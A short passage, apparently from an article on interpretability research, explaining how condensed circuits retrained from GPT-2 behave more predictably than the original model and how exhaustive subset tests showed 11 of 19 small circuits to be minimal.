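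Still, the retrained model can behave more predictably than the model it is meant to explain. In one test, GPT-2 had to work out who received something in a sentence. Earlier researchers had described the role of 26 attention heads in this task. Changing the information that one group of these heads carries should change the answer predictably. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but only 64.5% in the original model. The original presumably has other ways of reaching the answer, which condensation removed or weakened.

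Small circuits allow stricter checks. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the connections in 19 of them and found that 11 could not be made smaller without losing too much accuracy. This test is infeasible for a circuit with 400 connections, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. The result shows only that the retrained model needs all the connections in those 11 circuits. The connection count also leaves out any computation inside each head and layer, including what the added weights do.
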